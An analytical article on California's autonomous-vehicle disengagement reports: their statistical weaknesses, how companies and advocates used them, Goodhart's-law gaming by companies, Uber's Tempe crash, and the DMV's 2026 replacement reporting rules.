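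The counts behind these figures are too small to support the ranking. Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise had 27. If their underlying rates had been the same, Waymo would have expected 21.6 of the 48, so the data gave no reason to think either was ahead. With two more disengagements, Waymo would have lost first place. AutoX had two disengagements in 40,734 miles, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one per 5,600 miles to one per 168,000 miles, approximately. The companies in fifth, sixth and seventh place also had two each. Crowe warned that companies reported their own numbers and that most of them considered the reports misleading, but called the data the best information available. The table included the counts, but Crowe didn't point out how small they were.

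In February 2019, Waymo was at the top and Apple at the bottom. The 2018 figures had appeared briefly on the DMV's website before their official release, and a blog called The Last Driver License Holder copied some of them into a chart. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* passed them on, with 1.1 miles per disengagement for Apple and 11,154 for Waymo. (Waymo's own figure was 11,017.)

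MacRumors was more careful in the text than in the headline. It suggested that Apple might be driving harder routes, that its drivers might be especially cautious, or that its software might be less advanced. It noted that Apple had started testing later than other companies, and that companies had leeway in what they counted. It said Apple tested around Cupertino but didn't say where Waymo tested, and it gave neither company's mileage. It also didn't mention, and may not have known, that Apple had changed its definition of a disengagement partway through the period. Using Apple's count for the last five months, the gap between the two companies would have been less than sixfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

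Caveats like these gave readers a reason to be careful, but no idea how wrong the ranking might be. MacRumors could have attached the same caveats to a difference of only 20 percent. One of the most popular comments under the article called a car with a disengagement every mile "just a car" rather than a self-driving one.

A year later, Claims Journal reported that Apple had gone from one mile per disengagement to about 118. The report mentioned that Apple had also driven far fewer test miles, but not that the earlier figure came mostly from months in which Apple had counted nearly every disengagement. It was otherwise one of the more careful articles. It explained that definitions and test environments varied and quoted the DMV's usual warning against comparing companies, but it opened with Waymo's and Cruise's scores.

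### What companies said about their own scores

Companies with good numbers helped popularize the figure. In February 2017, Waymo presented its falling disengagement rate as "a marked improvement" in its technology. In February 2019, it published a graph of the rate and reported a drop from 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2017 to 0.09 in 2018. Waymo called this a 50 percent reduction and pointed out that it had more than tripled its California mileage at the same time. It wrote that safe progress depended on more than disengagement data, but also that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job".

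Waymo's next result was 13,219 miles per disengagement, 20 percent more than the year before. In 2020, however, the company wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do and did not distinguish it from others. Waymo could consistently have rejected comparisons with rivals while still treating its own trend as informative, but it rejected both uses.

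Waymo still ranked first, so it was not making excuses for a bad result. But its lead over Cruise had shrunk from more than twofold to 8 percent, which gave it a reason to want the comparison dropped. It repeated the objection in February 2021, when it again ranked first. According to Crowe, Waymo wrote that one year's rate could not predict real-world performance because its testing covered different vehicles, software and environments. Waymo took this position before its score fell by almost three-quarters in 2021, although it may already have expected harder streets and new hardware to lower it.

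Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, published his objections in January 2020, a month before the DMV released the new figures. He called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", and said it was a myth that disengagements showed whether a system was ready for commercial use. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or in situations the car could have handled. He compared this to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel. He promised that once Cruise's cars were ready for deployment, the company would publish a statistically sound comparison with human drivers in the same environment.

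Cruise tested in San Francisco and had ranked behind Waymo for years, so it had an interest in discrediting the ranking. But its 2019 score was 134 percent better than its 2018 score, so Vogt was criticizing a measure that was about to show his company improving.

A year later Cruise was advertising the same metric. In a blog post that Crowe quotes, it wrote that it had averaged "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles" in 2020 and more than 60,000 miles in the second half of the year. It had no reportable disengagements in the last three months, which it called a tenfold improvement on the same months of 2019. The factor of ten can't come from simple division, because there were no disengagements to divide by. Vogt had objected mainly to using the metric to compare companies and judge commercial readiness, and Cruise was now comparing itself with its own past. Still, the post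 gave little sign that the company considered the metric inadequate.

Aurora, another developer of self-driving technology, had the weakest score of the three. Chris Urmson, who had left Google's project and now ran Aurora, reported 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles for 2019, or about one every 95 miles. Aurora had driven only 13,429 autonomous miles in California that year. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020) wrote that it was "misguided" to use the statistics as a measuring stick. He wrote that the company preferred virtual testing and ran more than 735,000 virtual tests a day, and that its nearly unchanged disengagement rate was "by design".

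One of Aurora's practices makes that explanation plausible. In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Urmson distinguished "reactionary" disengagements, in which the operator saw a possible danger or disliked how the car was driving, from "policy" disengagements, in which the operator took over before any maneuver the software could not yet perform. For example, operators used to take over before every left turn across oncoming traffic, and stopped once the software could make the turn. A company that works like this will have many disengagements unrelated to danger.

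But Urmson's view of which numbers mattered had also changed along with Aurora's strategy. In September 2018, he had called miles driven "probably the most useful metric" in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, while noting that easy freeway miles were less instructive than city miles. By January 2020, he estimated that one virtual mile could be as valuable as 1,000 on the open road. Outsiders could check Aurora's road miles against its filing but had no comparable record of its virtual miles.

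Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told reporters in 2020 that some of the industry's objections were valid but that others came across as "disingenuous" because companies were not adequately explaining their disengagements. Nothing stopped the companies from attaching the missing context to the form.

People with no score to protect made the same objections as the companies. Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who called comparisons of companies' rates "worse than meaningless". Smith said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving many easy freeway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere.

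### Consumer Watchdog's case against Nuro

Advocacy groups used the figure to argue that companies were not ready. In early 2026, Consumer Watchdog called Nuro's California testing results "unsuccessful" and its technology "unproven", and it called Uber's plan to use that technology in robotaxis a reckless experiment. The group was also campaigning against an Uber ballot measure to limit the fees of injured people's lawyers, and it argued that only such a measure would let Uber get away with the plan.

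The filings support part of this. Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, far more than chance can explain, and Uber's future passengers could reasonably ask why. There might have been an ordinary reason, such as testing on the new Lucid vehicle that the partners planned to use, or Nuro's software might have gotten worse. Consumer Watchdog had the forms, which required Nuro to describe each of the 244 disengagements, but quoted none of the descriptions in its release.

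The filings do not show how dangerous Nuro's cars would be without a safety driver. If 1 in 100 of its disengagements prevented a collision, the cars would have about 15 collisions per million miles without one. If 1 in 10 did, they would have about 155. For a rough comparison, Templeton (2022) estimates in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that human drivers have a minor ding about once every 100,000 miles, or ten per million. Nuro's cars could therefore be slightly worse than human drivers or many times worse, depending on what share of disengagements prevented a collision, which the release doesn't include.

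Consumer Watchdog also quoted RAND's conclusion that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. This is a fair reason to call Nuro's technology unproven, but the release contrasts Nuro with Waymo and Zoox, whose 3.3 million and 1.2 million test miles are also far below RAND's threshold. Waymo has much better evidence of safety, but it comes from its driverless service. Nuro's low mileage in California means the public knows little about its cars, and isn't evidence that they drive badly.

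The group had drawn a more modest conclusion from the 2016 filings. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, it pointed to 124 disengagements at Waymo and 178 in only 3,125 miles at Delphi, and concluded that the cars still needed human supervision. This conclusion doesn't require ranking the companies. A company that reports that safety or a technical failure required a takeover every few dozen miles needs strong additional evidence before it removes the driver.

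### The defense of public reporting

John Simpson, then Consumer Watchdog's privacy project director, called the 2016 reports "the only way the public can find out what's happening" when companies test on public roads. He was nearly right, because other states required nothing similar and some of the companies published hardly anything else. Claims Journal called the data the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Hawkins's Verge article, *California’s self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they’re better than nothing*, made the same case.

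Some critics of the disengagement data understood why people used it. Fenwick (2020), a law firm, considered the data incomplete or misleading, but also described an "information desert" in which companies shared videos of controlled demonstrations and safety reports that read like promotional material.

The reports were most useful when a change in the numbers led someone to ask why. When Waymo's score fell in 2021, Templeton reported that the company attributed the drop to its move to a new platform based on a Jaguar car. Without the filing, the public would not have known about the drop.

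Someone can support publishing the reports without supporting their use to rank companies. The DMV could have published the counts and descriptions with each company's definition of a disengagement and its routes, so that readers could follow one company over time. Pete Kelly, who ran the research firm LMC Automotive, wanted the state to specify when a safety driver should take control and to require fuller descriptions of what the car had done. More detail would have made the data more useful, but it would not alone have stopped a published score from affecting how companies behave.

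### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because a number usually tracks what people care about only as long as nobody is trying to change the number itself. Once money or reputation depends on the number, people look for the easiest way to improve it, which may not be what the measure's designers intended.

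Miles per disengagement offers several cheap ways. Suppose that in every million miles, a company's cars get into 4 situations that would end in a crash without a takeover, and that its drivers make another 36 takeovers as a precaution. The drivers catch every dangerous situation and the company reports everything, so it has 40 disengagements and a score of 25,000 miles. It wants to double the score to 50,000, and it can do so in any of these ways:

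| What the company does | Reported disengagements per million miles | Crashes during testing | Crashes without a driver on the original routes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Improves the car, which halves both kinds of takeover | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Moves to routes that are half as difficult | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Reports only half of its takeovers | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Tells its drivers to wait longer | 20 | 0.4 | 4 |

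In the last row, the drivers make only 16.4 precautionary takeovers but react too late in one dangerous situation out of ten. All four companies have the same score, although only the first has a safer car and the last has made its testing more dangerous. A manager could make any of the other changes in an afternoon, while improving the car may take years of engineering.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that this made the disengagement "horse race" harmful. In an example he called made up, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The safety driver, who knows that the company wants good numbers, looks for cross traffic, sees none, and lets the car go through. Nobody gets hurt and the company has no disengagement to report, even though a trained driver let a car run a red light on a public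 road.

Koopman gave similar examples for routes and reporting. A company that wanted an excellent score could drive around an empty block at four in the morning in good weather, instead of crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. A company that counted a takeover only if a simulation predicted a collision could leave out one where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. He also pointed out that better safety practices, such as training drivers to take over sooner, can worsen the score.

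He did not accuse companies of doing any of this deliberately. He expected that people under competitive pressure, perhaps with a funding round approaching, would gradually come to settle borderline cases in their own favor and convince themselves that it was probably safe enough.

Brad Templeton also argued that a company should tell its safety drivers to take over "if anything seems at all scary", and that nobody should penalize the company for their caution. A driver should act even when a crash is unlikely, because missing a necessary takeover can kill someone, while a needless one only loses the company a little data. The driver in the invented company can't tell the 4 necessary takeovers from the 36 others when deciding whether to act. Any score that counts all 40 against the company gives it a reason to discourage the 36, and drivers who hold back from those will also miss some of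 the 4.

Templeton sketched a classification that would remove this penalty. A company would replay each event in a simulator and separate dangerous actions that would have led to contact, graded by severity, from actions that would only have broken a traffic rule. Drivers' unfounded worries would have their own class, as would breaks and the start of new trips. Drivers could then be as cautious as they liked without hurting the score. The company would still benefit from judging a worry unfounded, and Templeton acknowledged that without audits it would be hard to ensure that everyone measured the same way. But misclassifying an event at a desk is safer than hesitating in traffic because it puts nobody in immediate danger.

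Templeton and Koopman both wanted California to change what it measured. Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued that the public interest lay in safe testing, not in the quality of prototypes, and Koopman wanted companies to report on the safety of their road tests instead. Their argument is convincing for the testing stage, when a bad prototype with an excellent safety driver may endanger no one, but less so once a company plans to remove the driver, because the prototype's quality then matters to the public. Simpson and other defenders of the reports wanted to know about that quality before the driver was removed.

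### Evidence that companies responded to the pressure

Of these responses, changes in what companies count are the best documented. Apple openly narrowed its definition in 2018, after complaining in 2017 that inconsistent reporting had led to confusing press coverage. This shows that Apple cared how its numbers looked. It does not show that Apple chose the new definition to improve its rank, because it also had sensible reasons to leave out routine takeovers.

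*Uber Whistleblower* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) reports a much broader accusation from Robbie Miller, a former manager at Uber's self-driving unit. He accused companies of inflating the metric with "absurd definitions" of a disengagement, which erased thousands of safety-related ones. This remains one person's allegation.

Most of the evidence that companies chose easier routes comes from rivals accusing one another. Vogt wrote that companies avoided urban areas with cyclists and pedestrians and limited their cars' maneuvers to reduce disengagements. He named no company, and he was describing demonstration rides, which make up few of the miles in an annual filing. Fenwick also reports accusations that competitors made their miles easier over time so that the numbers would look like progress. Some companies clearly did not act on this incentive. Cruise kept testing in San Francisco, Waymo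 greatly expanded its testing there, and Aurora accepted a score more than a hundred times worse than Waymo's.

None of these critics described a real case in which a safety driver held back from a necessary takeover to protect a score. Urmson said that measuring by disengagement rate created an "odd incentive" for drivers to hesitate, but he was imagining what a driver might think. Such cases would be hard to find, because hesitation that ends without a crash leaves no record on the form. Companies also have a strong reason to prevent hesitation because, as Fenwick points out, even one crash that seriously harms someone could have grave consequences for a company and perhaps for the whole industry. That threat should keep managers from openly telling drivers to wait, but it does less to prevent small, unspoken pressures, since most hesitations end harmlessly.

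### Uber's target and the crash in Tempe

Uber's testing in Arizona comes closest to a documented case of the pressure that critics feared. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Within days, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in The New York Times that the company had been having trouble meeting a target of 13 miles per intervention, Uber's term for a takeover. The article relied on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the operation.

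The Times compared this with Waymo's average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. Lee (2018) questioned the comparison in Ars Technica because Waymo's figure excluded takeovers where there was no immediate danger, such as when a construction site confused the car, while Uber's may have included them.

For *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Anand obtained an internal Uber performance report for one week in March 2017. On a route around Arizona State University, Uber's cars averaged 1.3 miles between interventions of any kind. They drove 449 miles there without a "critical" intervention, meaning one in which the system handed back control or the driver prevented a likely collision. This implies about 345 interventions, none of them critical. Smith told Anand that the drivers appeared to step in regularly out of caution. If Uber's target for 2018 also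 covered every intervention, drivers could most easily have helped meet it by being less cautious.

In its own safety report, Uber described some of its earlier ways of measuring progress as creating "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported in November 2018. Business Insider explained that employees who saw management focus on miles driven without human help might feel pressured not to take control when they should. It gave no example of this happening.

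Managers also had other targets. In 2017 they told staff to "crush miles", according to former employees in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), and by the end of the year Uber said its cars were driving 84,000 miles a week. That fall, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Some employees heard that this was meant to spread labor costs over more miles, which Uber denied.

Business Insider found that in November 2017, a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They wrote that sudden maneuvers were themselves dangerous and that the safety driver should handle emergencies. An employee pointed out that the change might also make the ride smoother, but the emails don't show that this was the reason.

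The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to lessen the impact of an unavoidable collision, and relied on the safety driver instead. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

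The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing drivers ineffectively, and failing to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. It did not list the intervention target as a cause or contributing factor.

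The details of the crash are also evidence against a direct link. The driver wasn't watching the road, so she did not see Herzberg and decide to wait, as in Koopman's red-light example. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, but Uber told the NTSB that it based these rewards on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. California's rankings did not cover these tests, so any pressure from the 13-mile target came from inside the company.

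Uber's push for mileage has a more plausible connection to the crash. The company told the NTSB that using a single operator had allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Two operators Uber fired for using their phones told Wired they would never have done so with a colleague beside them. A second person in the Tempe car might have stopped the driver from watching a show, or might have seen Herzberg. However, the NTSB did not find that mileage goals caused the crash, and Uber said it had also switched to single operators because it had a simpler tablet for logging events.

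Miles per intervention did not capture the clearest warnings before the crash. On March 13, 2018, Miller emailed executives and lawyers that drivers had damaged cars nearly every other day in February, and urged them to put a second operator back in each car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem.

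After the crash, Uber promised better measures of safety than disengagements and miles. Koopman welcomed this in Safe Autonomy's *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), but also wanted every company testing on public roads to report how often its safety drivers became distracted.

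## What replaced disengagement reports in 2026

California stopped collecting disengagement counts in April 2026, seven years after Uber promised to find better measures. A year earlier, the state had proposed collecting more of them.

### How California dropped the metric

In 2024, state lawmakers passed a bill to require more reporting. Assembly Bill 3061, by Assemblymember Matt Haney of San Francisco, would have written disengagement reports into state law, along with reports of collisions and traffic violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

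The DMV's proposal of April 25, 2025 also kept the metric and gave it more weight. It would have added fields to the form and, unlike the 2022 rules, required companies to include their disengagements when they applied to deploy.

Companies sent written comments until June 9, and the DMV held a public hearing in San Francisco the next day. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, manufacturers, privacy advocates, consumer advocates and local transportation agencies attended. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the industry as "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Companies argued that disengagements, immobilized vehicles and system failures are all moments when the system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection to safety because drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons.

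The California DMV's first revision of the rules, open for comment from December 3 to 18, 2025, replaced disengagements with "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures", or performance-relevant system failures for short. A second revision was open for comment from January 21 to February 5, 2026, and the state adopted the rules on April 28. The DMV explained that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new data would reflect performance problems instead of cautious safety practices.

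The request deserves scrutiny because it came from companies that had looked bad under the metric. But people whose work wasn't being ranked, such as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, had criticized the rankings just as harshly. Consumer Watchdog had defended the filings as the public's only view of road testing. That was an argument for publishing information rather than for this particular count, so whether the public lost anything depends on what the new reports contain.

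The last annual disengagement reports covered driving through November 2025, and most of the new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, those duties began on August 26, 2026, leaving nearly nine months of test driving out of both sets of reports. Because the two sets never overlapped, nobody can work out how many of a company's disengagements would have counted as system failures under the new rules.

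The same rules allowed heavy autonomous trucks on California's roads. In August 2026, the Teamsters (2026) announced a lawsuit in Alameda Superior Court seeking to repeal the truck-testing rules, arguing that the DMV's process was fundamentally flawed.

### Two descriptions of the old rule

The old section 227.50 required companies to report only detected failures and deactivations needed for safety. The California DMV had chosen that wording to keep routine disengagements out, but in its final statement it wrote that the section had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

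If the 2026 description were right, Waymo would have broken the rule every year, since it openly left out thousands of routine switches. Apple would have followed the rule early on, when it counted nearly everything, and broken it later, when it counted more narrowly. Yet the DMV published filings based on the narrower reading for a decade.

The DMV was probably describing what some companies had sent it rather than what the regulation required. In the same statement, it complained of "overreporting" of routine deactivations, which is possible only if the regulation required less than companies reported. Either way, the DMV had written the definition and then gave two incompatible accounts of it, so some thirty companies could not reasonably be expected to apply it uniformly.

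The main weakness of the old definition of a disengagement was that each company decided which takeovers safety had "required". The DMV replaced the definition because it was supposedly too broad, but a narrower one still leaves that decision to the companies.

### The new reports

The rules adopted in April 2026 replace the single annual count with six kinds of report. The "Testing permit" column shows which test programs each report covers under the testing regulations.

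| Report | What triggers it | Who decides | When it is due | Testing permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-relevant system failure | A safety driver takes over in response to a malfunction | The company | Monthly, around the 15th | With a safety driver |
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a travel lane until someone retrieves or drives it | The company, mostly from observable facts | Monthly, around the 15th | Driverless |
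| Hard braking | The system's own braking crosses a fixed threshold | The company, from the car's data | Monthly, by the 30th | Both |
| Miles traveled | Autonomous driving on public roads | The company, from the car's data | Monthly, around the 15th | Both |
| Crash | A crash in California that federal rules make reportable | The company, using federal criteria | On the federal deadlines | Both |
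| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The officer | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if marked for priority review | Not limited to one permit |

A company with nothing to report for a period must say so, except for police notices. The DMV now receives most of the data within weeks, whereas the oldest entries in the annual filings were about fourteen months old when published. The sections that create the new reports set deadlines for companies but not for the DMV to publish the data.

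The DMV also wants to monitor cars after testing ends. It wrote in its final statement that the expanded data and its new powers to demand information would make incidents more visible during both testing and deployment.

### System failures

A performance-relevant system failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV requires a report when the safety driver takes over in response to one.

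In the earlier example of a cyclist at a crosswalk, the company clearly has to report the takeover if a camera cuts out and the driver brakes. If every component works but the software wrongly predicts that the cyclist will wait, the reporting requirement depends on whether a bad prediction is a "malfunction".

There are arguments for both readings. The definition includes situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the permitted categories of cause include weather, construction and other road users' actions, none of which is a broken part. But engineers usually distinguish a system that malfunctions from one that works as designed and still makes a bad decision. The same regulations make that distinction elsewhere, calling for evidence from companies of both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function".

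How a company interprets "malfunction" could greatly change its total. Khan and colleagues attributed only 17 percent of the disengagements with a known cause in 2022 and 2023 to hardware or software failures. A company that reads the word narrowly could leave out most of the rest, while a competitor that reads it broadly would report them all. Disengagement reports had the same problem with precautionary takeovers.

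One clear improvement is the added requirement that companies report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended. A company can no longer omit a failure because its simulation shows that the car would have missed a cyclist. It could still use a simulation to argue that there was no failure because the car was about to brake.

A malfunction doesn't trigger this report if nobody reacts to it or if the car then pulls over by itself. The count therefore still depends on how alert the safety driver is.

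Each entry gives the date, the time, the cause and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates the event to within about 11 meters from north to south. That is precise enough for a takeover map like the one the San Diego researchers drew. Entries don't have to include the software version, so readers can't tell from an entry whether the failures followed an update.

### Immobilized vehicles

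For driverless tests, the DMV replaced disengagements with vehicle immobilizations, which people on the street can see. An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane after which the car can't continue by itself and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

The report includes how long the car stood there, what the company tried before a human moved it, and how it left the lane. It also includes whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, stood on rail tracks, or was one of several cars from the same company stuck within 50 meters of each other. A reader can therefore distinguish a two-minute stop that was only a nuisance from one that blocked an ambulance, which the old form did not make easy.

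The definition is less clear about remote help. A remote assistant gives a car advice or a new goal but does not steer it. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off on an assistant's suggestion, nobody has retrieved or driven it, so the stop seems not to count. Yet the list of ways a car may have left the lane includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Companies could reasonably disagree about whether to count such stops, which may be common, since resolving them is a remote assistant's job.

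Immobilization counts also measure only one kind of failure. A car that keeps driving when it can't interpret a situation will have fewer immobilizations than one that stops, but it may be far more dangerous.

### Hard braking

The braking report leaves the least room for judgment. Under the adopted text, which kept the threshold from the winter's proposal, a company must report any braking by the automated system that meets all of these conditions:

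- the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (6.7 mph);
- it decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds;
- it is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

The speed lost is the deceleration multiplied by the time. At just over 5 meters per second squared, half a second of braking removes only about 2.5 meters per second, so the car has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. At 6 or more, half a second is enough. These invented cases assume constant deceleration:

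| Event | Speed limit | Deceleration (m/s²) | Time | Speed lost (m/s) | Reported? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Car brakes for a van that cuts in | 45 mph | 7 | 1.0 s | 7.0 | Yes |
| Car brakes for a drifting plastic bag | 40 mph | 6 | 0.6 s | 3.6 | Yes |
| Car jabs the brakes for no reason | 45 mph | 8 | 0.4 s | 3.2 | No, too short |
| Car brakes briefly behind a truck | 45 mph | 5.2 | 0.5 s | 2.6 | No, too little speed lost |
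| Car brakes from 35 mph to a standstill | 35 mph | 4.9 | 3.2 s | 15.6 | No, too gentle |
| Car makes an emergency stop for a child | 25 mph | 8 | 1.4 s | 11.2 | No, limit too low |
| Car enters a closed lane without braking | 65 mph | 0 | – | 0 | No |

The threshold captures both good and bad driving, since braking for the van may have prevented a crash and braking for the plastic bag may have nearly caused one. The California DMV wrote that it had narrowed the requirement to avoid overreporting of "benign safety maneuvers" that could mislead the public. It said it had chosen faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there.

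Companies must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object," and the distance and closing speed when braking began. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before impact. Hard braking was probably right if an object was 20 meters ahead and closing at 10 meters per second, which leaves two seconds, but probably wasn't if the object was 100 meters ahead and closing at 5 meters per second, which leaves twenty. The individual entries are therefore much more useful than a count of them.

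But the report omits many important events on city streets. California's default speed limit is 25 mph in business and residential districts, where cars meet the most pedestrians. The report also covers only braking by the automated system. If the car fails to notice a pedestrian and the safety driver brakes hard, the company has no braking event to report. It might have to report a system failure instead, if it decides there was a malfunction.

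### Miles and exposure

Each month, companies report how many autonomous miles each vehicle drove on public roads, with separate totals for miles with a safety driver and miles in driverless testing. Anyone calculating a rate of system failures can now leave out the driverless miles, because no safety driver was there to take over.

The totals still don't distinguish a freeway from a downtown street. This matters especially for hard braking because the events come only from faster roads but the miles come from all of them. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles in a month, and both companies' cars brake hard once every 1,000 miles on roads with limits of 35 mph or more:

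| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of miles on faster roads | 20% | 80% |
| Reportable braking events | 20 | 80 |
| Total miles per event | 5,000 | 1,250 |

Company A appears four times better even though the cars behave identically. The coordinates show where the events happened, but without the miles driven on each type of road, nobody outside the companies can correct the comparison. Journalists could therefore calculate "miles per system failure" or "miles per hard brake" and publish a new ranking every month that has many of the old faults.

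### Crashes and police notices

The DMV now asks companies for the crash reports they already send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's June 2025 order determines which crashes companies must report and when. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days. If the federal government withdraws the order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version.

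A crash is harder to redefine than a takeover, and the DMV can ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a crash. In tests with a safety driver, though, the number of crashes still depends partly on the driver.

Police notices are the only new reports that someone outside the company initiates. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV. The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged and record the alleged violation, time, place and license plate.

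Police notices can capture behavior that involves no takeover, hard braking or crash, such as running a red light at an empty intersection, but only where an officer is watching. A company whose cars drive in a heavily policed downtown will probably receive more notices than one operating in quiet suburbs, so comparing companies by these counts also requires comparable exposure.

### The safety case

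The new rules also require every company applying for a permit, even for testing with a safety driver, to submit a comprehensive description of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

The description must cover five areas. Functional safety deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function deals with a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation, such as a camera that confuses a faded lane marking with a shadow. The others are cybersecurity, operational safety, and "artificial intelligence safety", which the DMV says deals with risks unique to machine learning. The regulations also list fourteen topics, including testing methods, maintenance, and the company's response after a crash.

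Suppose a company claims that its cars will not enter closed freeway lanes. It might argue that staff add planned closures to the map in advance, that the cars recognize cones and barriers when the map is out of date, and that a car stops safely if the map conflicts with what it detects. It would support each step with evidence, such as tests at real closures and records of map updates. Unlike an average number of miles between takeovers, this argument gives a reviewer specific steps to challenge. The reviewer could ask, for example, what happens when a crew closes a lane early and a truck hides the first cones.

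The DMV weakened the requirement during the rulemaking. It dropped the word "completed" because companies refine a safety case throughout a system's life. It also decided that companies should describe how their evidence supports the argument but need not submit all of that evidence, which can be long and highly technical. After commenters said "material" was unclear, it removed a proposed requirement to submit a modified safety case within ten business days of a material change.

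That last change matters because a software update can make a car much worse. A company with a driverless testing permit must file a new application, with an updated description, to add a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. A new software version is not on that list. The DMV can still demand the current safety case through a request for information, but only if it has a reason to ask.

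The DMV may consult outside experts, and it prescribes no single standard because it believes none yet covers all of automated driving. A persuasive document could therefore satisfy a reviewer even if its argument is flawed. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the rules let the DMV decide whether an application is "sufficient" and never define "unreasonable risk". Companies may also redact confidential business information from the version the public can request, so outsiders may see less of the argument than reviewers do.

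### What 50,000 miles can establish

A company with light vehicles must now drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which may come from other states. The minimum for vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph is 10,000 miles.

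These distances are good for finding common problems. If a fault occurs on average once every d miles, at random, the chance that it appears at least once in 50,000 miles is

1 − e^(−50,000 ÷ d)

In 50,000 miles of driving, a fault that occurs on average once every 5,000 miles is almost certain to appear, and one that occurs once every 50,000 miles has a 63 percent chance of appearing. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only a 5 percent chance, even though a large fleet would encounter it many times a year.

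Completing the 50,000-mile minimum is very weak evidence about a car's injury risk. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.19 injury crashes per 50,000 miles. A car as safe as those drivers would have an 83 percent chance of covering that distance without one, and a car ten times as dangerous would have a 15 percent chance. A record with no injury crashes rules out only rates above about 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. That conclusion holds only for driverless miles, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes in the others.

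The requirement is also small compared with what large companies already drive. In 2025, Waymo's test fleet with safety drivers averaged 50,000 miles about every five and a half days. The minimum mainly affects companies that test little in California, as Aurora did in 2019.

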